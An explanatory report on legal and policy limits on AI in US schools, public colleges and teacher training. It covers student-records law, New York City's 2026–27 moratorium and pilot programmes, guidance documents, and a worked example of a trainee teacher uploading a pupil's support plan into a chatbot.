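# Ethical limits on AI in schools and public colleges: student data, sensitive topics and monitoring

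## What is being limited, and who can set the limits?

Limits on AI in education are rules about what an AI system may do with or to a student. School districts, college administrations, state legislatures and Congress all set them. The rules usually cover what information a system may have about a student, what it may discuss with the student, how much it may monitor, and what it may decide. For example, a rule against pasting a pupil's medical file into a chatbot limits the information the system has, while a rule that only a principal may order a suspension limits what it may decide. These areas overlap because software that monitors students also collects data on them, and somebody may later use that data in a decision.

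### Four kinds of system

Student-facing AI is a system that students use directly, most often a chatbot. One example is Playlab, a platform on which teachers build chatbots for their own classes. New York City Public Schools, the largest school district in the United States, approved Playlab and four other products for high-school pilots in 2026–27, at about 45 minutes a week per student. Only staff use staff tools, for example when a teacher asks a model to draft a lesson plan or a notice to families. The same product often belongs to both categories. Brisk Teaching began as a planning aid for teachers and is also one of the five products in New York's student pilots.

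Monitoring software scans students' accounts, files or devices and reports what it classifies as dangerous or forbidden. *Case Studies in AI*, a set of training slides from Missouri's school internet network, MOREnet, describes a typical arrangement in which a company records everything students do on school-issued devices, school accounts and the school's Wi-Fi, and alerts the school when its algorithm finds that someone may need to step in. Gaggle, a well-known product, looks for signs of self-harm and violence in students' school accounts. Detectors that estimate whether a machine wrote an essay also belong in this category because they produce flags.

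The last kind turns records into a score or a prediction. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes systems that combine attendance, past discipline and signs of behaviour into a risk score for future misconduct. Colleges use similar methods to estimate who will fail a course. A teacher can check a flag by looking at what the student wrote or did, but there may be nothing comparable to check a risk score against, because it concerns something the student has not done yet.

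New York's policy shows why the distinction matters, because it restricts some kinds of AI use and allows others. The district allows no student-facing generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or sound) from the classes for two-year-olds up to grade 8. High-school students may use it in AI-literacy lessons, career courses and the pilots. Staff may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or make decisions on placement, promotion and graduation. Assistive technology in a disabled student's official plan is exempt from the restrictions.

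### Guidance, policy, contract and law

A limit, such as a rule that a vendor may not use student data to train its models, can have very different force depending on where it is written.

If issued as guidance, the rule is only advice. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states write standard contract clauses that forbid such training without parental consent and cover deletion and independent audits, but no district has to adopt them. Guidance from a regulator carries more weight because it shows institutions how the regulator interprets the law. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) that neither the main federal law on student records nor its regulations expressly mention online educational software. Schools share records with software companies because the Education Department's guidance interprets an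 older exception as allowing it.

An institutional policy binds the institution's own people, but does not by itself bind the companies that make the tools they use. Staff in New York City may use only tools that have passed the district's data review, and a teacher who ignores that rule answers to the district. Such a policy is also easy to change, and New York City's current one covers a single school year. The district acknowledges that its review checks privacy and security, and that it does not yet have the capacity to assess algorithmic bias or whether a tool helps anyone learn.

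A contract can limit what the vendor does. If the company has promised not to train on student data, the school or college can enforce that promise, but the student, who didn't sign the contract, usually can't. These limits therefore depend on what the institution managed to negotiate. Thousands of American districts bargain separately with companies that know the product far better than they do, the Federation of American Scientists notes, and some simply accept the standard terms, which leaves the vendor to write its own limits.

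Laws apply whether or not anyone agreed to them, and they can also reinforce contracts. In New York State, a school vendor that uses education records for a purpose outside its contract breaks both the contract and state law. Some American laws on student data attach conditions to public money, while others bind companies directly. No single law covers all students or all four kinds of system.

### The basic American laws

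The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, and the department can ultimately withdraw that money. The law generally covers private colleges but not private schools, which generally receive no money from the department, according to a department guide that Murray State College reposts. Under FERPA, parents may see their child's education records within 45 days of asking and may challenge what is in them. The institution may not release those records without the parents' written consent unless an exception applies.

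An education record is material that directly relates to a student and that the institution, or someone acting for it, maintains. The Supreme Court considered the second condition in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), where parents objected to pupils marking one another's papers and calling out the grades. The Court found no violation, because a pupil who holds a classmate's paper for a few minutes does not "maintain" it in the way a registrar keeps a file or a permanent database. On that reasoning, a chatbot conversation that a company stores on a school's behalf is much more likely to be an education record than one that disappears when the pupil closes the window.

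Of FERPA's exceptions, the one that matters most for AI is the school-official exception. It lets an institution share records with an outside company, without asking parents, by treating the company as if it were staff. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* sets four conditions:

- the company does a job for which the institution would otherwise use its own employees;
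- the institution has direct control over how the company uses and keeps the records;
- the company uses the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and does not pass them on except as FERPA allows;
- the company fits the description of a school official, with a legitimate educational interest, in the institution's yearly notice of FERPA rights.

*Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the arrangement to online banking, where the firm that runs the website is in practice the customer's banker. "Direct control" is the condition that is easiest to interpret loosely. MOREnet's practical test is whether the school can have the data deleted on demand and limit what the vendor does with them. Yet the Department of Education accepts that a contract, or in some cases a product's terms of service, can establish direct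 control. The definition of an education record and the rules on disclosure to vendors may change. The department planned to propose revisions in September 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), but no proposal appears to have followed by early December.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is an eligible student?* explains that FERPA rights pass from parents to the student when the student turns 18 or enters college at any age. A sixteen-year-old who takes classes at a community college therefore holds the rights over the college's records, while the parents keep the rights over the high school's records. A college may still show its records to parents who claim the student as a tax dependent, as the University of Central Florida's *Do parents have the right to see education records* notes, but it is not required to.

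The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 regulates companies that run online services aimed at children under 13, or that know they are collecting personal information from them. Its protection ends when a child turns 13. These companies must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's data, let them review and delete it, and ask for no more than the activity reasonably needs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, lets a school consent in the parents' place, but only if the company collects the data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025 but left this school arrangement unchanged to avoid conflicting with expected FERPA changes (*Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2025).

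In 1974, the same year it passed FERPA, Congress passed the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), which covers what schools ask pupils. Under the law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions*, parents must consent before a pupil has to take part in "a survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals certain sensitive matters, such as political affiliation or mental health. MOREnet observes that district staff know this law less well than FERPA, and that it sometimes applies to surveys of school climate or emotional wellbeing. An app that asks pupils about their mood every morning could fall under the same rule. Federal interest in the law is growing. The Education Department recently restated the consent requirement in a letter to schools, Deseret News (2026) reported, and the Justice Department has issued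 an opinion on both laws. In *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the school superintendents' association, treats that opinion as a sign of tougher enforcement.

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 is the law behind much school monitoring, but it requires less than many people suppose. It sets conditions for E-rate, the federal programme that discounts internet service for schools and libraries. Districts received $10.5 billion from the programme between 2021 and 2025, according to *FCC opens comment period on E-rate's future* (Merod, 2026). To qualify for discounts on internet access, a school must hold a public meeting, adopt an internet safety policy and block *pictures* that are obscene, that are child pornography or that are harmful to minors. The policy must also include monitoring the online activities of minors, defined as those under 17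 according to *CIPA*, from USAC, the company that administers E-rate. The law does not specify how close the monitoring must be, and the FCC's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)* states that the Act does not require the tracking of anyone's internet use. So a district that buys software to read every document its pupils write is making its own choice, which the Act neither requires nor clearly forbids.

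States add their own student-data laws, and New York's Education Law 2-d is one of the stricter ones. The law, published by the New York State Senate as *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information* (2024), forbids selling students' identifiable data or using it for marketing. Vendors must encrypt the data, train the staff who handle it and use it only for the purposes in the contract. For each contract, the district must also state how the vendor will use the data, where the vendor will store it and what happens to it when the agreement ends. According to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *New York Education Law Section 2D* (2020), the regulations under the law require districts to keep data collection to a minimum. A vendor that breaks the rules faces civil penalties, and after an unauthorised release of data the state can bar it from accessing student data for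 up to five years.

European data-protection law is broader than FERPA, which covers education records held by federally funded institutions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person and binds schools, colleges and software companies alike. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such information. It must also define its purpose in advance and take no more data than that purpose requires. Consent is one of the grounds, but it is often a poor one for a public school because pupils are hardly free to refuse. The rights belong to the child from the beginning, even while parents exercise them, so they do not transfer from parent to child at 18. Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. In the United States, by contrast, using student data is broadly lawful unless a specific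 statute restricts it, so gaps between the statutes can leave some uses unrestricted.

### What makes a public college different

When a seventeen-year-old leaves a New York City high school in June and starts at a city college in September, Education Law 2-d stops applying, because it covers school districts and schools but not colleges. The E-rate conditions no longer apply either, and COPPA stopped covering the student at thirteen. FERPA still applies, but the rights under it pass from the parents to the student. Most of the student's new classmates are adults, who can agree to a product's terms themselves and whom a college has much less reason to supervise. Because fewer statutes are written for them, college students depend more on their college's policies and the protections in its contracts.

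Students at public colleges also have constitutional protections. The constitution's guarantees of free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches restrain government, which includes state universities. The Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a state college in Connecticut in *Healy v. James* (1972), after the college refused to recognise a left-wing student group. Public schools are also government bodies, though courts give them more latitude with children. The constitution generally does not bind private colleges, which owe their students what statutes require and what their own handbooks promise.

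Public money alone does not make an institution public in this sense. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting as the state when it dismissed staff, even though at least 90 percent of its budget came from public funds. Who created an institution and who controls it matter more. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of government if the government created it by special law, for governmental purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors. Many state universities easily fit that description.

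Each state's open-records law lets anyone demand documents from public bodies and defines which bodies it covers. That definition can differ from the constitutional test. A federal appeals court has treated the University of Pittsburgh as an arm of the state for constitutional purposes, yet Pennsylvania's 2008 records law largely excluded it and three similar universities. Where a records law does apply, it can conflict with FERPA. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Ohio's public Miami University from releasing student records in violation of FERPA. But the Congressional Research Service also cites a 2003 Vermont ruling that found courts "sharply divided" on whether FERPA overrides state disclosure rules. A reporter can ask a public college for its contract with a chatbot company, and perhaps for some of what students and staff typed into the product, while a private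 college can usually withhold both.

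## Which limits recur in guidance for schools?

The two most common limits in guidance for schools are that someone must check an AI tool before students use it and that an adult remains responsible for what it produces. The documents otherwise differ a good deal, partly because the bodies that write them have different powers. UNESCO can only recommend, the US Department of Education works mostly through grants, and states often publish model policies that districts may copy or ignore. A district can order a teacher to stop using a product, so New York City's policy is more specific.

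### International, federal and state guidance

In 2023, UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published the first global guidance on generative AI in education. It called on governments to protect data privacy by law and on schools to validate the tools they use. It also asked governments to consider an age threshold, which summaries describe differently. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* gives it as 13 for use in the classroom, while Beijing Normal University's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* refers to thresholds for independent use. A teacher of eleven-year-olds could put a chatbot on the board and question it with the class if the limit covers only independent use, but not if it covers all classroom use.

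In July 2025 the US Department of Education told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI-based teaching materials, tutoring and career advice within existing law, according to its press release. A summary by the State of North Dakota says this permission came with principles that educators should lead, students should learn to evaluate AI, people with disabilities should be able to use the tools, parents should understand how the tools work, and schools should comply with FERPA. None of these principles rules out a particular product or age group.

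The U.S. Department of Education also proposed to favour AI projects in its grant competitions, and more than 300 parties commented. Many asked for binding protections, such as parental consent before a school uses an AI tool, a duty on districts to vet vendors' privacy practices, and national rules on what suits each age. The department declined in its *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), arguing that states, districts and families are better placed to decide, but it added the phrase "age-appropriate" to the text. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, points out that the department did not define the phrase. He also thinks the department may come to regret avoiding parental consent, since opposition to AI and screens in schools is growing.

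The department's August 2026 guidance on classroom technology is voluntary too. Ellerson Ng's *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (2026) reduces it to five questions, including what learning problem a tool solves and what evidence shows that it works. EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026) notes that the department again left rule-making to states and districts. The department's annual privacy letter is firmer about PPRA, the law on sensitive survey questions. Ellerson Ng explains that schools must now get parents' written consent before such a survey, and that letting them opt out is no longer enough.

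State documents vary in scope. The California Department of Education's *Release of Model Policy* (2026) introduces a model policy for transitional kindergarten through grade 12, which a working group developed in response to a 2024 state law. The District of Columbia's education agency, OSSE, has a model policy for staff use. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Letter to Administrators Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Education Programs* (2026) is limited to individualized education programs (IEPs), the legally binding plans for disabled students' schooling. The board told districts to review their AI policies so that staff do not violate these students' rights.

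Organisations outside government have drafted more detailed rules for states to adopt. In *Preparing Our Schools*, the advocacy group ExcelinEd presents a model state policy, updated in October 2026, that would stop companies from selling students' personal information or training AI on it. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that affect matters such as discipline, placement, grading or surveillance.

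Ghana's national AI strategy for 2025–2035 gives schools much less guidance. Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026), in *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, examined it against a framework of six components, one of which covers responsible AI and the protection of learners. They found strong material on AI literacy, workforce skills and rural outreach, but underdeveloped material on disclosure of AI use, safeguards for children and the preparation of new teachers. The strategy also contains pictures that appear to be AI-generated and have no visible label.

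National AI strategies show a similar emphasis. Nyaaba and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 24 strategies, in which Schiff found much more about training AI experts and skilled workers than about using AI in classrooms or protecting learners. Shi's 2025 analysis of 50 strategies also found that governments frequently put the workforce first. Because both analyses cover national plans, they don't show how many schools have a given rule. For American districts, Nyaaba and colleagues cite Eutsler and others (2026), who describe policies as still emerging and often focused on academic integrity, responsible use, teacher guidance, data privacy and educational support. That list does not include monitoring or automated decisions. Many schools have simpler rules or none. According to ExcelinEd, nearly 40 percent of schools ban AI entirely.

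### Where the documents agree, and where they only seem to

The table sorts eight common limits by how far each document goes. The entries for UNESCO, ExcelinEd and Ghana come from published summaries and analysis, so a document missing from a row may still contain that limit in its full text. ExcelinEd and the Federation of American Scientists propose rules for states, and their entries describe what those rules would require.

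| Limit | Full limit | Partial or conditional limit | Left to others, or undeveloped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student data only in approved tools | New York City Public Schools; ExcelinEd (state list of approved tools) | UNESCO (schools validate tools); Federation of American Scientists (review before buying high-risk systems) | U.S. Department of Education |
| No training use | ExcelinEd | Federation of American Scientists (allowed if parents consent); New York City (state law confines vendors to the contract's purposes) | U.S. Department of Education |
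| Age limits | New York City Public Schools (no student-facing generative AI through grade 8) | UNESCO (consider a threshold of 13) | U.S. Department of Education ("age-appropriate", undefined) |
| Limits on monitoring | New York City Public Schools (no AI for behaviour monitoring) | Federation of American Scientists (ban or strict limits on facial recognition and threat scores); ExcelinEd (notice before collecting biometric data) | – |
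| Limits on sensitive subjects | – | New York City Public Schools (only qualified staff counsel students); US Department of Education (written consent for surveys on protected topics) | – |
| No automated decisions | New York City Public Schools (no AI for grading, placement, promotion or graduation) | Federation of American Scientists (AI never the sole basis) | U.S. Department of Education (existing law only) |
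| Disclosure | ExcelinEd (yearly notice to parents, and notice of each new tool); Federation of American Scientists (public impact assessment) | New York City Public Schools (notice to families in pilots) | U.S. Department of Education; Ghana |
| Human review | Federation of American Scientists (all high-stakes uses) | New York City Public Schools (staff answer for what they produce with AI); US Department of Education (educators should lead) | – |

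Some of the guidance agrees in wording but differs in what it requires. In New York, an "approved" tool has passed a check of its privacy and security, but it could still fail the checks that other organizations propose. A tool on ExcelinEd's state list would also have to fit what schools teach and be accessible to disabled students. The Federation of American Scientists would have districts record a high-risk system's error rates, who tested it, whether the tester had a financial interest in the sale, and whether the system treats some groups of students worse than others.

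Rules on human oversight also vary. A New York teacher is not allowed to use AI for grading, even if she checks every mark. Under the federation's proposal, a school could use an AI recommendation to place a student in a class, as long as a person reviews it and it is not the only basis for the decision. This allows schools to use helpful tools, but how well it protects students depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the recommendation.

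Disclosure rules differ in who is told what. ExcelinEd proposes sending every family a plain-language notice listing the approved tools and the reason for using each. The federation proposes that districts publish an assessment of a high-risk system before they acquire it, with a two- or three-page summary for parents. New York notifies families whose children take part in a pilot or an approved career programme. Staff can log in to a portal to find out whether any other tool is approved, but parents have to ask the principal.

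Guidance differs on predictive software. According to the North Dakota summary, schools may spend federal grants on models that identify students who need extra support. The Federation of American Scientists would prohibit schools from using predictions of misconduct to justify discipline without an individual human evaluation. These positions are compatible if schools use the scores only to help students. But both kinds of prediction can use data on attendance and past discipline, and a school that buys a model for one purpose may later use it for the other.

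Most of these documents give much less attention to what happens after approval. The federation's proposal covers this most fully, with yearly performance updates, a way to correct mistaken records, and appeals for students and parents. New York's policy includes contacts for families with concerns, but no appeal process. The documents cover sensitive conversations in even less detail. The city reserves counselling and crisis support for qualified staff, but its policy does not specify what an approved tool should do if a student mentions self-harm during a writing exercise.

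### New York City's 2026–27 policy

In March 2026 the district issued draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories. News 12 reported that teachers had a green light to brainstorm lesson ideas and draft materials, provided a person reviewed the results before anyone distributed them. Stricter rules covered student data and important messages to families, and an AI translation could not be the final version of such a message. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits organised parents with forcing the much tougher policy that Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced on 2 September, eight days before school started.

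The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers can still use AI to make a printed worksheet for seven-year-olds, but the children may not use the program themselves. Companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. Outside organisations that teach in school buildings during school hours must follow the policy, while after-school providers receive only guidance aligned with it.

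High schools may apply for any of five pilots. The district caps the pilots at 50,000 students in total and five classes per school. Each student may join only one pilot. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) puts the 50,000-student cap at roughly 17 percent of high-school students.

| Pilot | What students do | Expected use per week |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes |
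| Edia | Work through maths with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos that the teacher chooses | 20–40 minutes |
| Playlab | Use apps built for one assignment and check the output for bias | 45 minutes, with two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design an AI solution to a community problem over a semester | One class period |

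These amounts are less exact than they look. For Brisk Teaching, the district also specifies one or two sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, which makes 30 minutes at most. Officials have also described the tools inconsistently. In the transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the mayor says that none of the five is a chatbot. But Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar, and that teachers use Playlab to build them. The mayor may have meant general-purpose products, since he then named ChatGPT and Claude.

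The exemption for assistive technology covers any technology specified in a disabled student's IEP or 504 plan (a plan of accommodations under federal disability law). The district must provide this technology regardless of its AI policy, and the team that writes the plan decides what the student needs. A looser exception covers "other necessary tools" that disabled students and English learners use outside such plans. City officials gave Chalkbeat two examples: eye-tracking technology that lets students with cerebral palsy type, and an app that helps students who are learning English talk to their teachers.

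The policy's rules for teachers and other staff ban AI for grading, behaviour monitoring and placement, and require qualified professionals to develop all special-education documents. The policy does not specify whether "behavior monitoring" includes software that scans school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence, so it is unclear how the ban affects products such as Gaggle.

Every tool must pass a review called ERMA, which News 12 describes as a ten-step process. The vendor has to sign an agreement on student information, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards. The NYC Mayor's Office promised a much broader review that would also consider ethics, earlier research and effects on learning, but ERMA currently covers only privacy and security. The pilots also had to meet other criteria, such as leaving the thinking to the student, but the district was still developing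 what it calls "a limited evaluation plan" for them.

The city also said that it would remove 38 products already in use, or disable their AI features, but it did not name them. Getting the list took more than a month of requests, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). It included widely used reading and maths curricula and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed itself. Several companies insisted that their products contained no AI of the prohibited kind and said they did not know why the city had flagged them. A few others had switched off the AI features and received permission to continue. Chancellor Kamar Samuels acknowledged that schools might have more AI than the 38 products, because companies add it in updates. The district is relying on the companies to report such changes.

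Officials have not set out a clear way to enforce the policy inside schools. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow it. Requests to buy software for less than $25,000 now go through an additional review, which may catch new products but not tools that teachers already use. Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, the city's teachers' union, objected that schools and teachers would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software complied, and he wanted the city to start at the source.

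### The case for and against a moratorium

Samuels's main argument for the moratorium is that children learn by struggling with hard problems, so a tool that removes the struggle takes away part of the lesson. Mamdani added that he had not seen a study showing benefits for elementary or middle-school students, apart from company-sponsored research. On this view, the seller must prove that a product helps before a child uses it, as a school would expect of a new reading programme.

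Research supports part of this argument. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people who depend heavily on AI do worse on tests of critical thinking. Those studies report correlations, and weaker thinkers may simply rely on AI more. The review also cites generally positive results for intelligent tutoring systems, and finds that tools that prompt students to reason do better than chatbots that give them answers. Favero and colleagues conclude that schools should not reject AI altogether. Their evidence supports keeping answer-giving chatbots away from children more strongly than it supports banning every generative tool, and New York's moratorium through grade 8 does not distinguish between those chatbots and other generative tools.

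Privacy gives parents another reason to want a pause. Action Network's petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* objects to Amira, a reading tutor that records children's voices, saying that parents cannot find out how the company uses the recordings. State guidance tells schools not to allow the collection of biometric data without parents' input, but the petition says that schools widely used Amira without that input. In New York, 222 schools were using Amira when the city announced that it would turn off the product's AI. A stricter contract might also have solved the problem, but only if the district had insisted on one and checked that the company complied.

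A large district can also use a ban as leverage. A parent advocate told Education Week (2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove their most problematic features, and the companies that switched off AI to stay in New York's schools are early evidence of this. A small district would probably have less success. Los Angeles may add to the pressure, since Education Week quoted a campaigner there as saying her district now had a moratorium too.

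Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, called the ban "well-intentioned" but wrong. He said teachers were already using these tools to give students faster feedback and to prepare lessons that parents could use at home. In Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, warns that sweeping bans could take useful technology away from students with special needs and English learners. On paper, New York's exceptions address much of her concern, but they will work only if teachers know which tools are exempt. One expert told Education Week to expect odd, unforeseen borderline cases.

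Supporters of AI education told Gould that school is the best place to learn about the technology because teachers can offer support and safeguards. Their argument is hard to dismiss, since the moratorium doesn't restrict a twelve-year-old's use of a chatbot on a phone. Critics of the March draft had already complained that it ignored students' use of AI outside school, and Chalkbeat found little more on the subject in September. Samuels said that schools would need parents' help.

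The city presents its policy as a year of study, after which it will decide what to change. A coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and experts is due to make recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. All five pilots are in high schools, so they may show whether 15 minutes a week of Quill helps high school students, but they will produce almost no evidence about the younger children the moratorium covers.

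## What limits apply to teachers in training?

A trainee teacher on a school placement answers to both her college and the school. FERPA gives her rights over the records her college keeps about her, and the college decides which AI tools she may use in coursework. At the school she does part of a teacher's job and sees children's marks and support plans. The district's rules on those records apply to her even though the district doesn't employ her.

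In the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), the US Education Department accepted that a university may let another organisation run its students' practical training, and may share their records for that purpose. The department also said a school may treat "practicum and fieldwork students" as school officials, so a trainee can read a pupil's records without the parents' consent. The school may refuse, but if it agrees, it must use reasonable methods to limit the trainee to records she has an educational reason to see. That would include records of the reading difficulties of a boy she teaches, but not his sister's discipline file.

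### A support plan in the college's chatbot

Suppose a trainee at a public college is teaching a seventh-grade English class and wants to give one boy useful feedback on his essay. She pastes the essay and his IEP, or special-education support plan, into the chatbot her college licenses.

The IEP is the school's education record because it concerns one pupil and the school keeps it. His parents hold the FERPA rights over it, even when the college's system has a copy. The essay's status is less certain. In *Owasso*, the case about pupils marking one another's papers, the Supreme Court left open whether FERPA protects the grades on work that a teacher has already collected. An essay in the school's learning platform looks much more like a school record than a page the trainee photographed in the boy's notebook does. If the college stores the trainee's chat, the chat may also become an education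 record about her, one that contains the private details of a child who has never attended the college.

Her permission to read the IEP does not cover sharing it, because the school-official exception limits both how she uses the record and whom she gives it to. She may use it to help the boy with his writing. Sending it to the college and its chatbot supplier is a further disclosure, which the school has not agreed to.

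The college's contract does not give the trainee the right to send the boy's data to the supplier. It can bring the supplier within the school-official exception for the college's own records, but the boy's school has no direct control over that supplier and cannot tell it to delete the plan. If the supplier has promised not to train its models on anything users enter, the contract probably still protects the boy's essay in practice, as well as the trainee's coursework.

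The approval therefore has to come from the school or district, or from the boy's parents in writing. A mentor teacher's approval is enough only if the district lets teachers make that decision. In New York State, the district would also need its own contract with the supplier under Education Law 2-d. FERPA's consent rule no longer applies if the trainee removes everything that could identify the boy, but an essay about his family and a detailed account of his disability may identify him even without his name.

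Federal law lets the college and district decide much of their arrangement themselves. The Education Department rejected a stricter standard partly because it would have required formal contracts with every outside helper, including parent volunteers. The department recommended written agreements as one way to clarify responsibilities. A placement agreement could name the AI tools that trainees may use with pupils' work and give the district control over the data, but FERPA does not require the agreement to mention AI. FERPA also does not require training for people who handle records, but the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the federal special-education law, requires it for anyone who collects or uses identifiable information under that law. The school should therefore have explained the confidentiality rules to the trainee before she used the IEP.

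The same reasoning applies to software that doesn't use AI, such as a college cloud account where a trainee saves a lesson plan that includes a named pupil's diagnosis. Chatbots make the problem more common because they give more useful answers when the user supplies more detail.

### The Claude for Teachers clarification

Qualified teachers face a similar problem when they sign up for a tool on their own. On 14 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, launched a free version for individual schoolteachers. Its examples included uploading rosters, attendance records and teachers' notes, according to Maher, Smith and Zittoun's *Anthropic Launches Free “Claude for Teachers” AI Tool* (2026), a briefing by lawyers who advise Connecticut districts. The lawyers warned that teachers might already be signing up for a tool that no district had bought or managed.

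A week after the launch, Anthropic added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data. On 28 August it changed the examples to de-identified data. The update to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* says using identifiable student information "requires authorization from the school or district". Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, wrote that teachers who upload student work without further district approval might breach FERPA, because the work could identify a student.

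Teachers still needed approval even though Anthropic had promised not to train its models on these conversations. Its terms may add to the confusion, since they call the person who opens an individual account the "Controller" of the data, while under FERPA the school should have control. Anthropic now tells teachers without authorisation to leave out identifiable information, which works only if they read the instruction and know what counts as identifiable. In the version for schools and districts, launched on the day of the clarification, the district accepts the terms and its administrators can read or delete teachers' chats. This gives the district much firmer control of pupils' data but leaves teachers with somewhat less privacy.

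Trainees do not fit easily into either version. The company lists classroom teachers, librarians, counsellors and other certificated staff as eligible, but does not mention student teachers. Adult students come under its ordinary consumer terms, so a trainee who uses a personal account may not have the protections that apply to schools.

### Ethics as knowledge and as a rule

Most international guidance treats AI ethics as something teachers should learn. UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for teachers sets out 15 competencies in five areas, one of which is ethics. In that area, teachers start with ethical principles, move on to safe and responsible use, and eventually help write rules. Governments can build courses around the framework, but it does not bind trainees, so a trainee who pasted an IEP into the wrong system would not be breaking a UNESCO rule.

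The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) are also non-binding. They came out on 5 March 2026 and update a 2022 edition, according to *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* by ETUCE, the European teachers' union body that contributed to them. They include questions for teachers and schools to ask about a tool, such as whether teachers avoid entering sensitive or identifiable information. If the answer is "no", the school may need to consult the provider or add safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily have to reject the tool.

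In one of the Commission's scenarios, which is close to the trainee's, a school is testing a tool that helps score essays, and there are concerns about uploading pupils' work to outside platforms. The Commission suggests five questions, including what data the tool collects and whether the school can restrict its privacy settings. None of the five is about who has the authority to approve the upload, so a teacher could answer them all carefully and still send an essay without permission.

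The guidelines also explain binding European law, including a rule that protects trainees themselves. In education, the EU's AI Act bans most software that infers emotions. A college may use such software in role-play to train teachers, but only if the results cannot affect a trainee's evaluation or certification.

In the United States, the *AI Framework for Educator Preparation* (2026) from the American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education (AACTE) comes closer to the worked example. AACTE wants trainees to be familiar with the partner school's platforms, privacy rules and acceptable-use policy before they begin placements. It also wants colleges to protect trainees as students, with people rather than autonomous scoring systems deciding on admissions, placement observations, complex portfolios and recommendations for certification.

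The framework's most contentious proposal is a "right to refuse". Trainees could decline to use AI tools that compromise their privacy, violate their cultural or religious values or conflict with disability accommodations, and colleges would offer another route to the degree and licence. AACTE qualifies this with "to the extent feasible". Sparks (2026) notes in *How Should AI Shape Teacher Education?* that states could find the proposal tricky to implement, and that teachers may find it harder to refuse once they have a job. AACTE represents more than 500 college programmes but does not license teachers, and its framework contains no curriculum or standards. Trainees therefore gain the right only if their college or state adopts it.

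Accreditors have more power, because they judge whether a preparation programme meets professional standards. The Council for the Accreditation of Educator Preparation (CAEP) has so far given programmes no reason to make a reluctant trainee use AI. CAEP's *Preparing Educators for AI Supported Instructional Planning* notes that none of the professional standards it cites requires generative AI. The document covers lesson planning and leaves institutional policy and procurement to earlier guidance.

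Colleges can turn advice into rules of conduct. The College of Education at the University of Central Arkansas (2026) asks for course policies that list which uses of generative AI are prohibited, permitted or required, along with penalties and any exceptions. A trainee there can check the policy to see whether she may draft a lesson plan with a chatbot. A course that requires AI could conflict with the right to refuse it that AACTE sets out, unless the instructor writes an exception for trainees who object.

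### Licensing portfolios and classroom video

More than a dozen American states require new teachers to submit a portfolio, which typically includes lesson plans, classroom video, pupils' work and the candidate's reflections. Sparks reported in *AI Can Help Teachers Craft Their Assessment Portfolios. Is That Cheating?* (May 2026) that none of the states requiring portfolios for a first licence or recertification had specific guidance on using AI to prepare them. Alabama and Tennessee left AI practices to districts, and Maryland regarded portfolios as the colleges' responsibility.

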